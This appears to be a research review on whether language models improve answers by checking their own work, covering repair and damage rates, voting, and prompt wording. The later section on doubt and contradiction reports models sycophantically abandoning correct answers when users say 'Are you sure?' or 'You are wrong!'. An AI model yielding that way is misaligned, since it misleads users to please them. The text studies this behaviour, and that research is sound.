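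Yang and colleagues call this value an upper bound, but if a model starts above it, accuracy falls to it. Their procedure also made constant rates more likely, because the prompt in each round included only the latest of the model's answers. When a user keeps asking in one conversation, all the earlier answers stay in the prompt.

If the damage rate is zero, the break-even point is 100% and every repair raises accuracy. With a repair rate of 20%, accuracy would rise from 50% to about 95% after ten reviews. Yang and colleagues tested this case by ending the reviews of a question once its answer was right. Knowing when to stop requires an answer key, so the result shows the value of external feedback, not self-correction.

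### Why the rates change

A second pass can correct an answer only if the model was capable of getting it right. *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues, 2024) argues that models sometimes get questions wrong despite having the knowledge to answer them, and that the extra text of a review helps them correct these mistakes. The gains in its experiments on commonsense questions were small. When GPT-3.5 had explained its first answer, review raised its accuracy from 75.9% to between 76.0% and 76.5%.

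A model that has misread the question or learned a wrong fact is likely to repeat its error when it reviews its answer. In a hypothetical set of 100 wrong answers, 50 are slips that each review has a 40% chance of repairing, and 50 are misunderstandings that no review repairs. On average, the first review repairs 20 of the 100 errors, or 20%. Only 30 of the remaining 80 are slips, so the second review repairs 12, or 15%. The third repairs about 11% of the rest. The repair rate falls because slips make up a smaller share of the remaining errors after each review, even though the chance of repairing each slip stays at 40%.

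Harder questions and stronger models can have a similar effect. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave three older models 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. DeepSeek's model answered 94% correctly and repaired 16.7% of its errors, while two weaker models repaired 27% and 29%. Li suggests that a stronger model makes fewer but "deeper" errors, such as setting up the problem wrongly. However, DeepSeek made only 30 errors, so the difference in repair rates could be chance, and the models classified their own errors. Li's results over three rounds of self-correction fit the idea better. At a constant repair rate, DeepSeek would have corrected about 42% of its errors, but it corrected only 20%. The weaker models came fairly close to the totals expected at constant rates.

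Li asked for corrections only when the answer was wrong, so the experiment can't show whether review would have raised overall accuracy. DeepSeek corrected five answers, so reviewing all of them would have lowered its accuracy if it had also changed more than five of its 470 right answers (about 1.1%) to wrong ones.

Rates measured on one mix of questions may also predict accuracy poorly on another. Reitich gave a small model arithmetic problems at five levels of complexity, along with worked solutions from a different model. Rates averaged over all levels predicted the resulting accuracy to within one percentage point on new problems with the same mix. On problems of a single level, predictions from the averaged rates were off by an average of 7.1 points, compared with 3.8 for predictions from that level's own rates.

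In *MarkovScale*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore apply the break-even rule to each question separately. They train small networks to predict the model's initial accuracy and both rates from the question, and skip the review if the predicted accuracy is above the break-even point plus a margin for error. Their full system, which also decides when to stop reviewing, did better than ordinary repeated review and majority voting in their tests. But training the networks takes many questions with known answers, which someone asking a chatbot for help doesn't have.

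### When checking is easier than solving

By the same formula, solving a problem again doesn't raise accuracy. If a model replaces its first answer with an independent second attempt, the new answer is right with probability A whatever the first answer was. The repair rate is A and the damage rate is 1 − A, so the break-even point is A itself and accuracy doesn't change. A model that is right 90% of the time would repair 90% of its wrong answers but gain nothing, because it would also damage 10% of its right answers, which are nine times as numerous. For a review to help, the model must recognise right answers better than it produces them.

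In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call this advantage the generation–verification gap. They had models answer each question 128 times and score their own answers, then discarded the low-scoring ones. The gap is the accuracy of the remaining answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. If 40% of all a model's answers are right and 55% of the remaining ones are right, the gap is 15 percentage points.

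Sudoku is a standard example of a task where answers are, in principle, much easier to check than to find. Solving a puzzle can take a long search, but checking a completed grid only requires confirming that it matches the given digits and that no digit repeats in any row, column or box. On four-by-four puzzles, Qwen2-72B was right 8.8% of the time, and selecting among its own answers added 17.0 percentage points. Three smaller models in the same family gained essentially nothing. Song and colleagues suggest that even an easy check takes some reasoning, and that the models had seen many examples of checked mathematics in training but few of checked Sudoku grids.

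Checking a calculation may mean doing it again. For example, 347 × 286 is 99,242. The last digit must be 2, because 7 × 6 = 42, but the wrong answer 99,342 also passes that test. To be certain, the checker has to multiply again or use another method that takes about as much work. Factual questions offer even less to check, since a model that doesn't know when a treaty was signed can't work out the date by looking at its answer. On a set of trivia questions, the gap was below one percentage point for every model that Song and colleagues tested, including one that answered 41% correctly.

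The gap grew when a stronger model did the checking and shrank when a stronger model wrote the answers, presumably because the stronger model's mistakes were harder to spot. Song and colleagues also retrained models on the answers the models had approved, then repeated the process. Within two or three rounds, the gap nearly vanished and the answers became less varied. The models dated from 2024 or earlier and hadn't been trained as assistants, so the exact figures don't apply to current systems.

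### Majority voting and shared errors

If a model solves a problem twice and gets two different answers, there is no reason to prefer the second, but a third attempt can break the tie. Majority voting extends this to any number of attempts. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) reports that majority voting produced a gain of 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K in the work that introduced it for language models.

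If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, a majority vote of three independent attempts is right 64.8% of the time, and a vote of eleven about 75%. If each attempt is right only 40% of the time, the same votes are right 35.2% and about 25% of the time. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves in general that more attempts make the model's most common answer more likely to win the vote. This lowers accuracy when that answer is wrong.

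When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes. If 40% of attempts are right and the rest are spread evenly over six wrong answers, a large vote will almost always be right. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) uses this to make repeated review useful even when damage is more common than repair. If each review corrects 10% of wrong answers and spoils 15% of right ones, accuracy settles at 40%. A vote over many separate runs can still find the right answer, as long as the runs that fail end in different wrong answers.

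Voting among repeated attempts can lower a model's accuracy on most questions and still raise its average. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that a vote of 64 attempts lowered small models' chance of success on most problems in a hard science test. Imagine three yes-or-no questions that a model gets right 10%, 10% and 60% of the time. A very large vote would change these chances to about 0%, 0% and 100%. The model would do worse on two of the three questions, but its average accuracy would rise from 27% to 33%.

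Voting between different models works best if they make different mistakes. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how much shared errors reduce the value of a vote. If the correlation between voters is γ, the vote share of n voters is about as stable as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)γ) independent voters. At a correlation of 0.2, a hundred voters are equivalent to about 4.8 independent ones, and adding more never raises that above five. If something about a question misleads most of the voters, adding more of the same voters can't correct the result.

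In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Giving weaker models equal votes probably contributed to the low score, but if the errors had been independent, they would have mostly cancelled out.

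Written reasoning can make a single model's errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. On a set of mathematics problems, the chance that two wrong answers from the smaller model matched was 38% without reasoning and 51% with it. The chance rose in all ten comparisons across five tests. Agreement between attempts is therefore weaker evidence of correctness than it seems. But the models were more accurate overall with reasoning, and the average share of problems on which fewer than half of the attempts were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. This left fewer problems on which the pattern of errors could decide the vote. On the mathematics problems, voting removed about a quarter of the remaining errors in both modes.

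Shared errors are a bigger problem for self-review than for voting. The model reviews its work with the same gaps in its knowledge, and reading its first answer may lead it into the same mistake. Voting uses fresh attempts made without seeing that answer, though these also often repeat each other. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, grouped solutions to the 2024 AIME competition by similarity and found an average of only about 2.5 distinct approaches in 32 attempts.

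Bilal and colleagues combined the two methods by having small models review and revise eight attempts separately before voting. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 56.2% this way, compared with 49.8% for an ordinary vote of eight. But each attempt went through four rounds of a rewrite, a critique and a correction, which added 96 calls to the original eight. The comparison therefore doesn't show that revision raises accuracy more than using the same amount of computing for extra attempts.

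The arithmetic of a review also applies to a method that overrules a majority vote. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) counts the wrong votes the method corrects as rescues and the right votes it spoils as regressions. If the vote is right 90% of the time, the method raises accuracy only when the share of wrong votes it corrects is more than nine times the share of right votes it spoils.

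### How many accepted proofs are wrong

A verifier that is right 90% of the time can still accept as many wrong proofs as right ones. If 100 of 1,000 proofs are right, and the verifier misjudges 10% of the right proofs and 10% of the wrong ones, it accepts 90 of the 100 right proofs and 90 of the 900 wrong ones. If 500 were right, it would accept 450 right proofs and 50 wrong ones, so only 10% of the accepted proofs would be wrong. Its acceptances become less reliable as the problems get harder, because fewer of the proofs it receives are right.

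Checking every accepted proof again would help if the second check's mistakes were independent of the first's. It would accept 81 of the 90 right proofs and 9 of the 90 wrong ones, leaving one wrong proof in ten. But a verifier that missed a gap because it shares the author's misconception will probably miss it again. In the extreme case, the second check accepts the same 180 proofs, which raises confidence in them without improving accuracy.

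The problem is worse for a harness that keeps generating proofs until its verifier accepts one. If only 1% of attempts are right, the verifier correctly accepts 0.9% of all attempts and wrongly accepts 9.9%, so the first accepted proof has a one-in-twelve chance of being right. When the verifier rejects a right proof, the harness usually tries again, but accepting a wrong proof ends the search. Verifiers that rarely accept wrong proofs, such as formal proof checkers, are therefore especially valuable. If the verifier in the first example still rejected 10% of right proofs but accepted only 0.1% of wrong ones, about 1% of the proofs it accepted would be wrong.

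## Experiments that tell a model to check its own answer

In 2023 several research teams reported large gains from telling a model to criticise its answer and try again. One team raised accuracy on a set of commonsense questions by around 15 percentage points. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that such gains depended on the answer key. The earlier teams had used the key to stop the model as soon as its answer was right, so it could not change a right answer to a wrong one.

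### Reviews with and without the answer key

Huang and colleagues ran the reviews both ways. They asked the model a question, asked it to look for problems in its answer, then asked the question again with this feedback in the prompt. The table gives percentage accuracy on school arithmetic (GSM8K), commonsense questions with five options (CommonsenseQA) and questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA).

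| Model | Test | First answer | One review | Two reviews | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4 | CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

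The answer key alone could explain most of GPT-3.5's gain on the commonsense questions. Suppose a model learns each time that its answer was wrong and picks at random from the options it has not yet tried. With four options left and two more attempts, it will find the right answer half the time. That would raise accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9% without any reasoning, close to the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached.

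Without the answer key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on these questions fell by about half. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant, so asking the model to find problems with its answer pushes it towards one of them. GPT-4's accuracy changed less. After one review, its right answers on GSM8K fell from 191 to 183, the drop that Reitich analysed, and its other changes were small enough to be chance. Huang and colleagues also tried three different review prompts on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, and none raised accuracy on arithmetic or commonsense questions.

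Some of the reported gains came from a poor first prompt. In one writing task, the text had to include every concept on a long list, and the review prompt explained this more clearly than the first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment, self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they put the clearer instruction into the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

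In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field and found no study in which a model had successfully corrected itself using only feedback it was prompted to write, except on a few tasks exceptionally well suited to self-correction. Self-correction did work with reliable external feedback or after extensive further training.

### Faults that were not there

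In *MatSciBench*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) recorded how answers changed when five non-reasoning models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, reviewed their solutions to 1,025 textbook problems in materials science. The reviews changed 342 answers from right to wrong and 233 from wrong to right.

Combined with the models' final scores, these counts imply that about 67% of the first answers were right. The repair rate was then about 14% and the damage rate about 10%, so the models started above the break-even point of about 58%. They lost more accuracy on easy problems (2.6 points) than on hard ones (1.1 points), which is consistent with the formula.

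In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had criticised a correct solution for a nonexistent fault. Needless changes to rounding or precision accounted for another 8.7%. The models also overlooked real errors. In 56.1% of the cases where a wrong answer stayed wrong, the model had just repeated it.

Such answers are hard to check. One problem, for example, asks how much stress a spring steel must withstand before it deforms permanently, given its stiffness E and the energy U that each unit of volume must be able to store. The answer is √(2UE), or 926 megapascals, and a reviewer who has forgotten the formula can't tell from the number whether it is right. Letting the models write and run Python code helped more than asking for a review, and raised four of the five models' scores by 0.7 to 2.7 points.

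Results vary more across a wider range of models and tasks. Zhang tested 29 open-weight models on up to three tests each, and telling the models to review their answers lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 model-test combinations. Accuracy fell in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on a test of whether a causal claim follows from given correlations. On the causal test, Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy rose from 56.1% to 83.7%, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's fell from 81.7% to 40.4%.

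Some of the gains may again reflect poor first attempts. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, gained a lot on GSM8K but started from only 17.4%. Gemma2-9b-it, a model of similar size and age, solved 87% of the 100 GSM8K questions used for GSM-Symbolic. The gap suggests that something in the set-up held Llama back, such as the wording of the prompt or a limit on answer length. Zhang used different settings for different models, and at least one run allowed only 256 tokens per answer. In such a set-up, a second attempt can fix many errors that the model would not normally make.

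### Logic puzzles whose answers are easy to check

Stav and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which they expected a second look to help. The clearest example is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, in which the solver must make a set of variables true or false so that every clause of a formula holds. A small formula might have three clauses:

(x₁ or not x₂) and (x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₃).

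Suppose a model's answer sets x₁ and x₃ to true and x₂ to false. The first two clauses hold, but the third fails because x₁ and x₃ are both true. Switching x₂ to true and x₃ to false satisfies all three. With 20 variables there are over a million possible assignments, but checking any one of them still takes only one pass through the clauses.

The first prompt asked a model for an assignment that satisfies every clause. The second told the same model to act as a strict and sceptical verifier, check the clauses one at a time, and either confirm the assignment or correct it. This second prompt did not reveal whether the assignment was right.

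Stav and colleagues used three prompts on two harder tests. BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH) contains 23 kinds of reasoning task. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) consists of expert-level questions, from which they took multiple-choice questions without images. The first prompt asked for an answer. The second asked for a critique of that answer, and told the model not to assume that it was right or wrong and to report an error only if it could identify a specific mistake. The third asked for a new solution that used the critique, or kept the original logic if the critique had found nothing.

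The table gives accuracy before and after self-correction. The last row is for Gemini 3 Pro, except on HLE, where Stav and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro because Google had withdrawn the Gemini 3 Pro preview.

| Model | SAT | BBEH, open answers | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
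| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

Every model improved on the SAT puzzles, most by a wide margin. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite corrected 53 of its 92 wrong assignments (r = 58%) and changed one of its 142 right ones to a wrong one (h = 0.7%). Its break-even point, r/(r + h), is about 99%, but this estimate is rough because only one right answer became wrong. At these rates, a model that already solved 95% of such puzzles would still gain from checking.

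The same calculation gives a very different result for Gemini 2.5 Pro on HLE. The model started at 34.16% accuracy, and self-correction repaired 10.56% of all its answers and damaged 9.32%. That is 16.0% of the wrong answers repaired and 27.3% of the right ones damaged. At those rates, the break-even point is a starting accuracy of 37.0%, just above the model's own, so it gained only 1.2 points. These percentages fit a set of 161 questions with 17 answers repaired and 15 damaged, and a difference that small could easily be chance. Stav and colleagues had 200 questions but excluded those on which a model returned no response.

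The other four models gained more on HLE, but this is weak evidence that they could detect their errors. DeepSeek V3.1 corrected 30 of its 173 wrong answers but changed 17 of its 27 right answers (63%) to wrong ones. It was not recognising its right answers well, and its score rose mainly because it started with so few of them. All four models started below 20%, the expected score from random guessing on questions with five options, so even replacing their answers at random might have helped.

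The gains on SAT and BBEH may also be partly due to the first prompts, which asked for less written working than the later ones. The first SAT prompt did not tell the model to go through the clauses one by one. On BBEH's open questions, the first prompt called the model a "precise short-answer engine", while the last one asked for reasoning as well as an answer. Stav and colleagues made sure that the later prompts added no information about the task. Even so, a single prompt that asked for the same working before the first answer might produce part of the gain.

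Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate BBEH's 23 kinds of task for how much reasoning they need and how easy their answers are to check. The gain from self-correction, averaged over the five models, correlated with both ratings (0.54 for reasoning and 0.65 for ease of checking). Accuracy rose by 16.2 points on zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out facts such as who lives in which house. It fell by 4.3 points on film recommendations, where there is no clear rule for checking an answer. But the relationship is loose, since zebra puzzles were rated fairly low for ease of checking, and the task rated highest, which concerns matching brackets, gained only 3.1 points.

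Three word games were used to test whether reviewing an answer helps when there is no single right one. In Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue on 98.7% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Gemini 3 Pro replaced 38.4% of its clues, and its average score rose from 1.89 to 2.07. Frequent revision was not always harmful, since Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite replaced 85% of its clues and also improved.

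### Whether weaker models repair more of their errors

Li found that the strongest of three models repaired the smallest share of its errors on school arithmetic, and called this an "accuracy-correction paradox". Stav and colleagues' results suggest that the pattern depends on the task. On BBEH's open questions, Gemini 3 Pro was by far the most accurate of five models but repaired the smallest share of its errors, about 9%. On SAT the order reversed, with Gemini 3 Pro repairing all seven of its errors and Mistral Large, the weakest model, repairing about half. Li's explanation, that strong models are left with deeper errors, fits the BBEH result. The depth of an error matters less on SAT, where checking each clause will expose a wrong assignment however the model arrived at it.

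Li also asked each model whether its wrong solutions were correct. GPT-3.5 labelled 81.5% of them incorrect but repaired 26.8%. Claude 3 Haiku labelled 10.1% incorrect and repaired 29.1%, so it must have repaired many answers that it had accepted when asked directly, presumably because it solved the problem again during the review. Li tested only wrong solutions, so the 81.5% figure doesn't show that GPT-3.5 could tell right answers from wrong ones.

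In a further test, the model named the step it thought was wrong, then tried again with this hint. The repair rate fell from 26.8% to 15.5% for GPT-3.5 and from 29.1% to 12.8% for Claude. A hint that points to a correct step may well distract the model from the wrong one. Li writes in the summary that the hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek's repairs rose from five to eight out of 30, too few to show an effect in either direction.

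### Several rounds of review

In *Think Twice*, Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a review prompt that repeated the question, gave the model's previous answer without the working, and asked the model to answer again. They tested five models that reason before answering, using competition mathematics, a second set of mathematics problems, graduate-level science questions and programming tasks.

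One review produced small but unusually consistent gains. Each model's average score rose by 1.0 to 1.8 points, and no model did worse on any of the four tests. On the 2024 AIME competition, DeepSeek-R1 improved from 79.7% to 82.0%. QwQ-32B improved from 80.3% to 82.1% after one review and 83.1% after three. Tian and colleagues think that leaving out the old working frees the model from its earlier line of thought. The prompt also didn't ask the model to find problems, which may have prevented false criticisms like those recorded in MatSciBench. Neither explanation is certain, because the experiment didn't compare this prompt with one that kept the working or asked for faults.

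Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, found that repeated self-review could undo early gains in accuracy. They had six models, most of them small, review their answers up to five times, with all the earlier answers still in the prompt. The questions tested either whether a model could tell what an ambiguous pronoun refers to or whether it repeated common misconceptions, and each came in an open-ended and a multiple-choice version. Accuracy on the open-ended questions improved in the first one or two rounds, then levelled off or fell as the models began to replace right answers with wrong ones.

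On the multiple-choice versions, the models rarely changed their answers, so they lost few right answers and corrected few wrong ones. But in Huang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 abandoned about half of its correct choices, so a fixed list of options doesn't guarantee that a model will keep its answers. The prompts could explain the difference, since Huang and colleagues had the model write a critique before it chose again.

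Longer answers are also harder to check because they may leave something out, and a review that looks only for errors in the text can easily miss an omission. *RefineBench* (2025) grades answers to 1,000 problems from 11 fields against checklists of what a good answer should contain. Most models did not improve significantly over five rounds of self-review. Reasoning models kept improving the parts they had already addressed, and models generally struggled to identify which checklist items they had missed.

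### Spending the same computing on votes

A review takes extra computing, so users often need to know whether it does better than a majority vote that uses the same amount. Most of these studies didn't make that comparison. In Tian and colleagues' tests, QwQ-32B wrote shorter responses in later rounds, so an answer with three reviews used about as many tokens as three fresh attempts. A fair comparison would therefore be with a majority vote of three, but they did not report how that would have scored.

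Huang and colleagues compared voting with a debate between copies of a model, rather than with review by a single model, using equal numbers of responses. Three copies of GPT-3.5 answered each GSM8K question, read one another's answers and revised their own. After one round of debate, which took six responses in all, accuracy was 83.2%, compared with 85.3% for a vote of six independent answers. After a second round, which brought the total to nine responses, accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 88.2% for a vote of nine. Debate was still more accurate than a single answer (76.7%), but this seems to be mostly because it also combined several attempts.

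Bilal and colleagues got better results from review by having small models revise eight attempts before voting. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 29.4% with an ordinary vote of eight. Repeatedly rewriting the attempts without a written critique raised this to 55.6%, and adding the critique raised it to 58.0%, so most of the improvement came from rewriting. For the stronger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the corresponding scores were 79.0%, 80.4% and 81.6%. The ordinary votes, however, used far less computing than the revisions.

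More rounds did not reliably help either. With eight attempts per question, Ministral-8B scored 45.0% on a set of competition problems after two rounds, 35.0% after three, 42.5% after four and 40.0% after five. These scores are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests the set had only 40 problems, so much of the variation could be chance.

After a majority vote over many of a model's answers, further reasoning by the same model adds little. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* starts with a vote over 16 answers from an open reasoning model to each of 150 competition questions. The model then produces eight more responses, which overrule the vote only if enough of them agree on a different answer. They rarely overruled it when five or six had to agree, and never did when seven or eight had to. Using the outputs of programs written by the model worked better. When at least six outputs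 had to match, overruling the vote corrected 2.6 errors per 100 questions and introduced none.

When the vote was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 only 43% of the time, so choosing more carefully among those answers can't correct every error. Althoubi compared plain voting with methods that give more weight to answers in which the model appears more confident. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and test clearly beat the plain vote.

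Voting works best when all correct attempts give the same answer, as they do when a problem has a single numerical solution. But a SAT puzzle may have many satisfying assignments, so ten attempts could all be right and all be different. Checking each attempt against the puzzle's clauses is a much better way to choose among them. Stav and colleagues did not compare self-correction with voting or repeated sampling, but voting would probably be a weaker alternative on SAT than on their other tasks.

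### Evidence on reasoning models

A reasoning model already checks some of its work before it answers, which should leave fewer easy errors for a later review to correct. The effect of review varied among the reasoning models in Zhang's experiments. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B gained 6.5 points on GSM8K. It corrected 48.1% of its wrong answers and changed 4.2% of its right answers to wrong ones. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B lost 1.8 points on the yes-or-no reading questions. Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 answers on GSM8K and made 31 right answers wrong, but Zhang's limit of 1,024 tokens had cut off about half of its first chains of thought, so this result is weak evidence of how review affects such a model when it has finished its reasoning.

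Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model in any of these experiments, damaged very few right answers. On BBEH's open questions, self-correction repaired 1.8% of all its answers and damaged 0.4%. This puts the break-even point near 95%, well above the model's starting accuracy of 80.9%. Accuracy rose only 1.4 points because most of the wrong answers stayed wrong. On HLE, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 27.3% of its right answers to wrong ones, so even a strong reasoning model can abandon many right answers when the questions are hard enough.

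None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or the Claude Fable models, so it is unclear how often those models would correct wrong answers or spoil right ones when told to check their work. When a model already gets nearly every answer right, as Astra did on the physics calculations set by Chandra and colleagues, a check has few errors to correct.

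## How the wording of the check and the author of the answer change the result

Requests for a second look differ in how much doubt they express. "Please verify your answer" leaves open whether the answer is right, "I don't think so, are you sure?" implies that it is wrong, and "Are you sure?" falls in between, because people seldom say it about an answer they accept. Changing an answer may be sensible if the person who doubts it knows the subject. But researchers who study such challenges send the same words after right and wrong answers, so a challenge gives the model no information about which answers are wrong.

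### Doubt and contradiction

In the FlipFlop experiment, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (*Are You Sure?*, 2023) challenged ten models' answers to seven kinds of classification question. On average, the models changed 46% of their answers and their accuracy fell by 17 percentage points. These averages combine five challenges, three of which state that the answer is wrong.

| Challenge | Right answers changed (%) | Wrong answers changed (%) | Change in accuracy (points) |
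|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 21.4 | 30.6 | −7.2 |
| "Are you sure?" | 24.8 | 36.4 | −8.1 |
| A user with a PhD in linguistics disagrees | 43.9 | 57.8 | −17.9 |
| The user's teacher called the answer wrong | 52.2 | 64.2 | −22.8 |
| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 54.4 | 68.9 | −22.9 |

Putting "I don't think so" in front of "Are you sure?" nearly tripled the loss of accuracy. Under every wording, the models changed a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones, so they were not changing answers at random. They still lost accuracy because most of their first answers were right and replacing a wrong answer doesn't always produce a right one. The first answers were typically about ten words long, so they contained little reasoning to check.

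Saadat and Nemzer ran a similar test in *Certainty robustness* (2026), with four newer models and 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. They sent "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong!" as separate replies to the same first answer. The table gives the number of right answers, with the numbers repaired and damaged in brackets.

| Model | First answer | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
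|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 (+7, −2) | 166 (+11, −14) |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 (+6, −72) | 114 (+11, −30) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 (+10, −9) | 49 (+11, −93) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 (+12, −6) | 77 (+18, −14) |

Newer models can thus lose more accuracy than those of 2023, but the loss depends on the combination of model and wording. Claude abandoned 71% of its right answers when told it was wrong, but mild doubt hardly affected its score. GPT-5.2 abandoned 54% of its right answers after mild doubt and fewer after a flat contradiction. Saadat and Nemzer suggest that different challenges trigger different conversational habits, but they recorded only whether the answers were right, so the reason is unclear. After "Are you sure?", Gemini's repair rate was 22.6% and its damage rate was 1.2%, which puts its break-even point at about 95%. Its initial accuracy of 84.5%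 was below that point, and its accuracy rose, although nine changed answers are too few for a precise estimate.

A model may change its answer when it answers again, even if nobody challenges it. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy), Huang and Zhang (2026) therefore replayed each conversation with and without the challenge and compared how often the answer changed. They tested eleven recent models on 240 short moral dilemmas. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5-mini changed its answer 38.1 percentage points more often than without a challenge. When the user mildly disputed the answer without offering another, the difference was only 4.7 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, with a difference of 13.1 points for the opposite opinion and 21.7 for the mild dispute. Across the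 models, susceptibility to one kind of challenge was almost unrelated to susceptibility to the other.

Huang and Zhang also used an arithmetic task, in which the model tracks two counters through many rounds of a short program. Without a challenge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed new calculations in 15% of its replies. Under four of the six polite challenges, the share rose to between 70% and 91%, and at least 84.6% of those replies reached the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any calculation, and when the user stated an opposing opinion, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. Counting only changed answers would not distinguish these two reactions.

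### Neutral wording and zero temperature

In the 2024 paper *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, Liu and colleagues recommended neutral wording and a sampling temperature of zero for self-correction. In one of their examples, a model was asked where you can find a snake in tall grass, and it correctly answered "field". When the next prompt asked it to "find problems", it replied that snakes also live in other places and eventually switched to "tropical forest". When the prompt instead asked whether this was "the most appropriate answer", the model made the same point but kept "field" because the question mentions tall grass.

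Liu and colleagues compared three sets of review prompts. The first asked for problems, the second asked whether the answer was correct or incorrect, and the third contained no such words. The table shows each model's average accuracy over several sets of questions.

| Model | First answer | Find problems | Correct or incorrect | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.8 | 69.1 | 73.5 | 75.9 |
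| GPT-4 | 89.1 | 80.5 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8 | 62.1 | 71.8 | 74.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.2 | 56.0 | 55.8 | 56.1 |

The neutral prompts raised every average, but by about one point or less. Their main benefit was avoiding the losses seen with the other two sets of prompts, which reached 11.7 points for Llama.

Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of the next token. Suppose a model is choosing between "yes, my answer is right" and "no", and gives "yes" the probability p at a temperature of 1. At temperature T, the probability of "yes" becomes

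p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)).

If p is 70%, the probability of keeping the answer rises to about 84% at a temperature of 0.5 and approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. At zero, a model that leans towards keeping its answer will never abandon it by chance. But a temperature of zero doesn't correct a bias in the prompt. If a leading question has lowered p to 40%, the model will always choose "no".

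Later results support the advice about wording better than the advice about temperature. Even in Liu and colleagues' own tests, higher temperatures weakened self-correction in GPT-3.5 but had little effect on GPT-4. Laban and colleagues always chose the most probable token, which is equivalent to zero temperature, and still recorded large losses. Tian and colleagues got small but consistent gains from reasoning models with a plain, neutral request to answer again. But neutral wording doesn't reliably protect right answers. Under Stav and colleagues' neutral prompts, DeepSeek V3.1 still replaced most of its right answers to very hard questions with wrong ones.

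No single neutral wording works best everywhere. In *When to Rethink*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested eight ways of checking with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that answers questions about images. With five prompts, the model gave a direct yes-or-no verdict on the answer, judging it from a different angle each time, and tried again after a "no". Accuracy with these prompts ranged from 47.2% to 52.4% on general questions about images. The prompt that did best on those questions was only fourth best on questions about tables.

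The other three methods had the model write its own checking questions and answer them before giving a verdict. It scored 53.7% on the tables with one question and 51.4% with three, and accuracy also fell on the other two tests. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model carries its original uncertainty into its questions. They conclude that a check needs a clear criterion, which is plausible, but their comparison didn't isolate the effect of having one.

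### Errors in the model's own text

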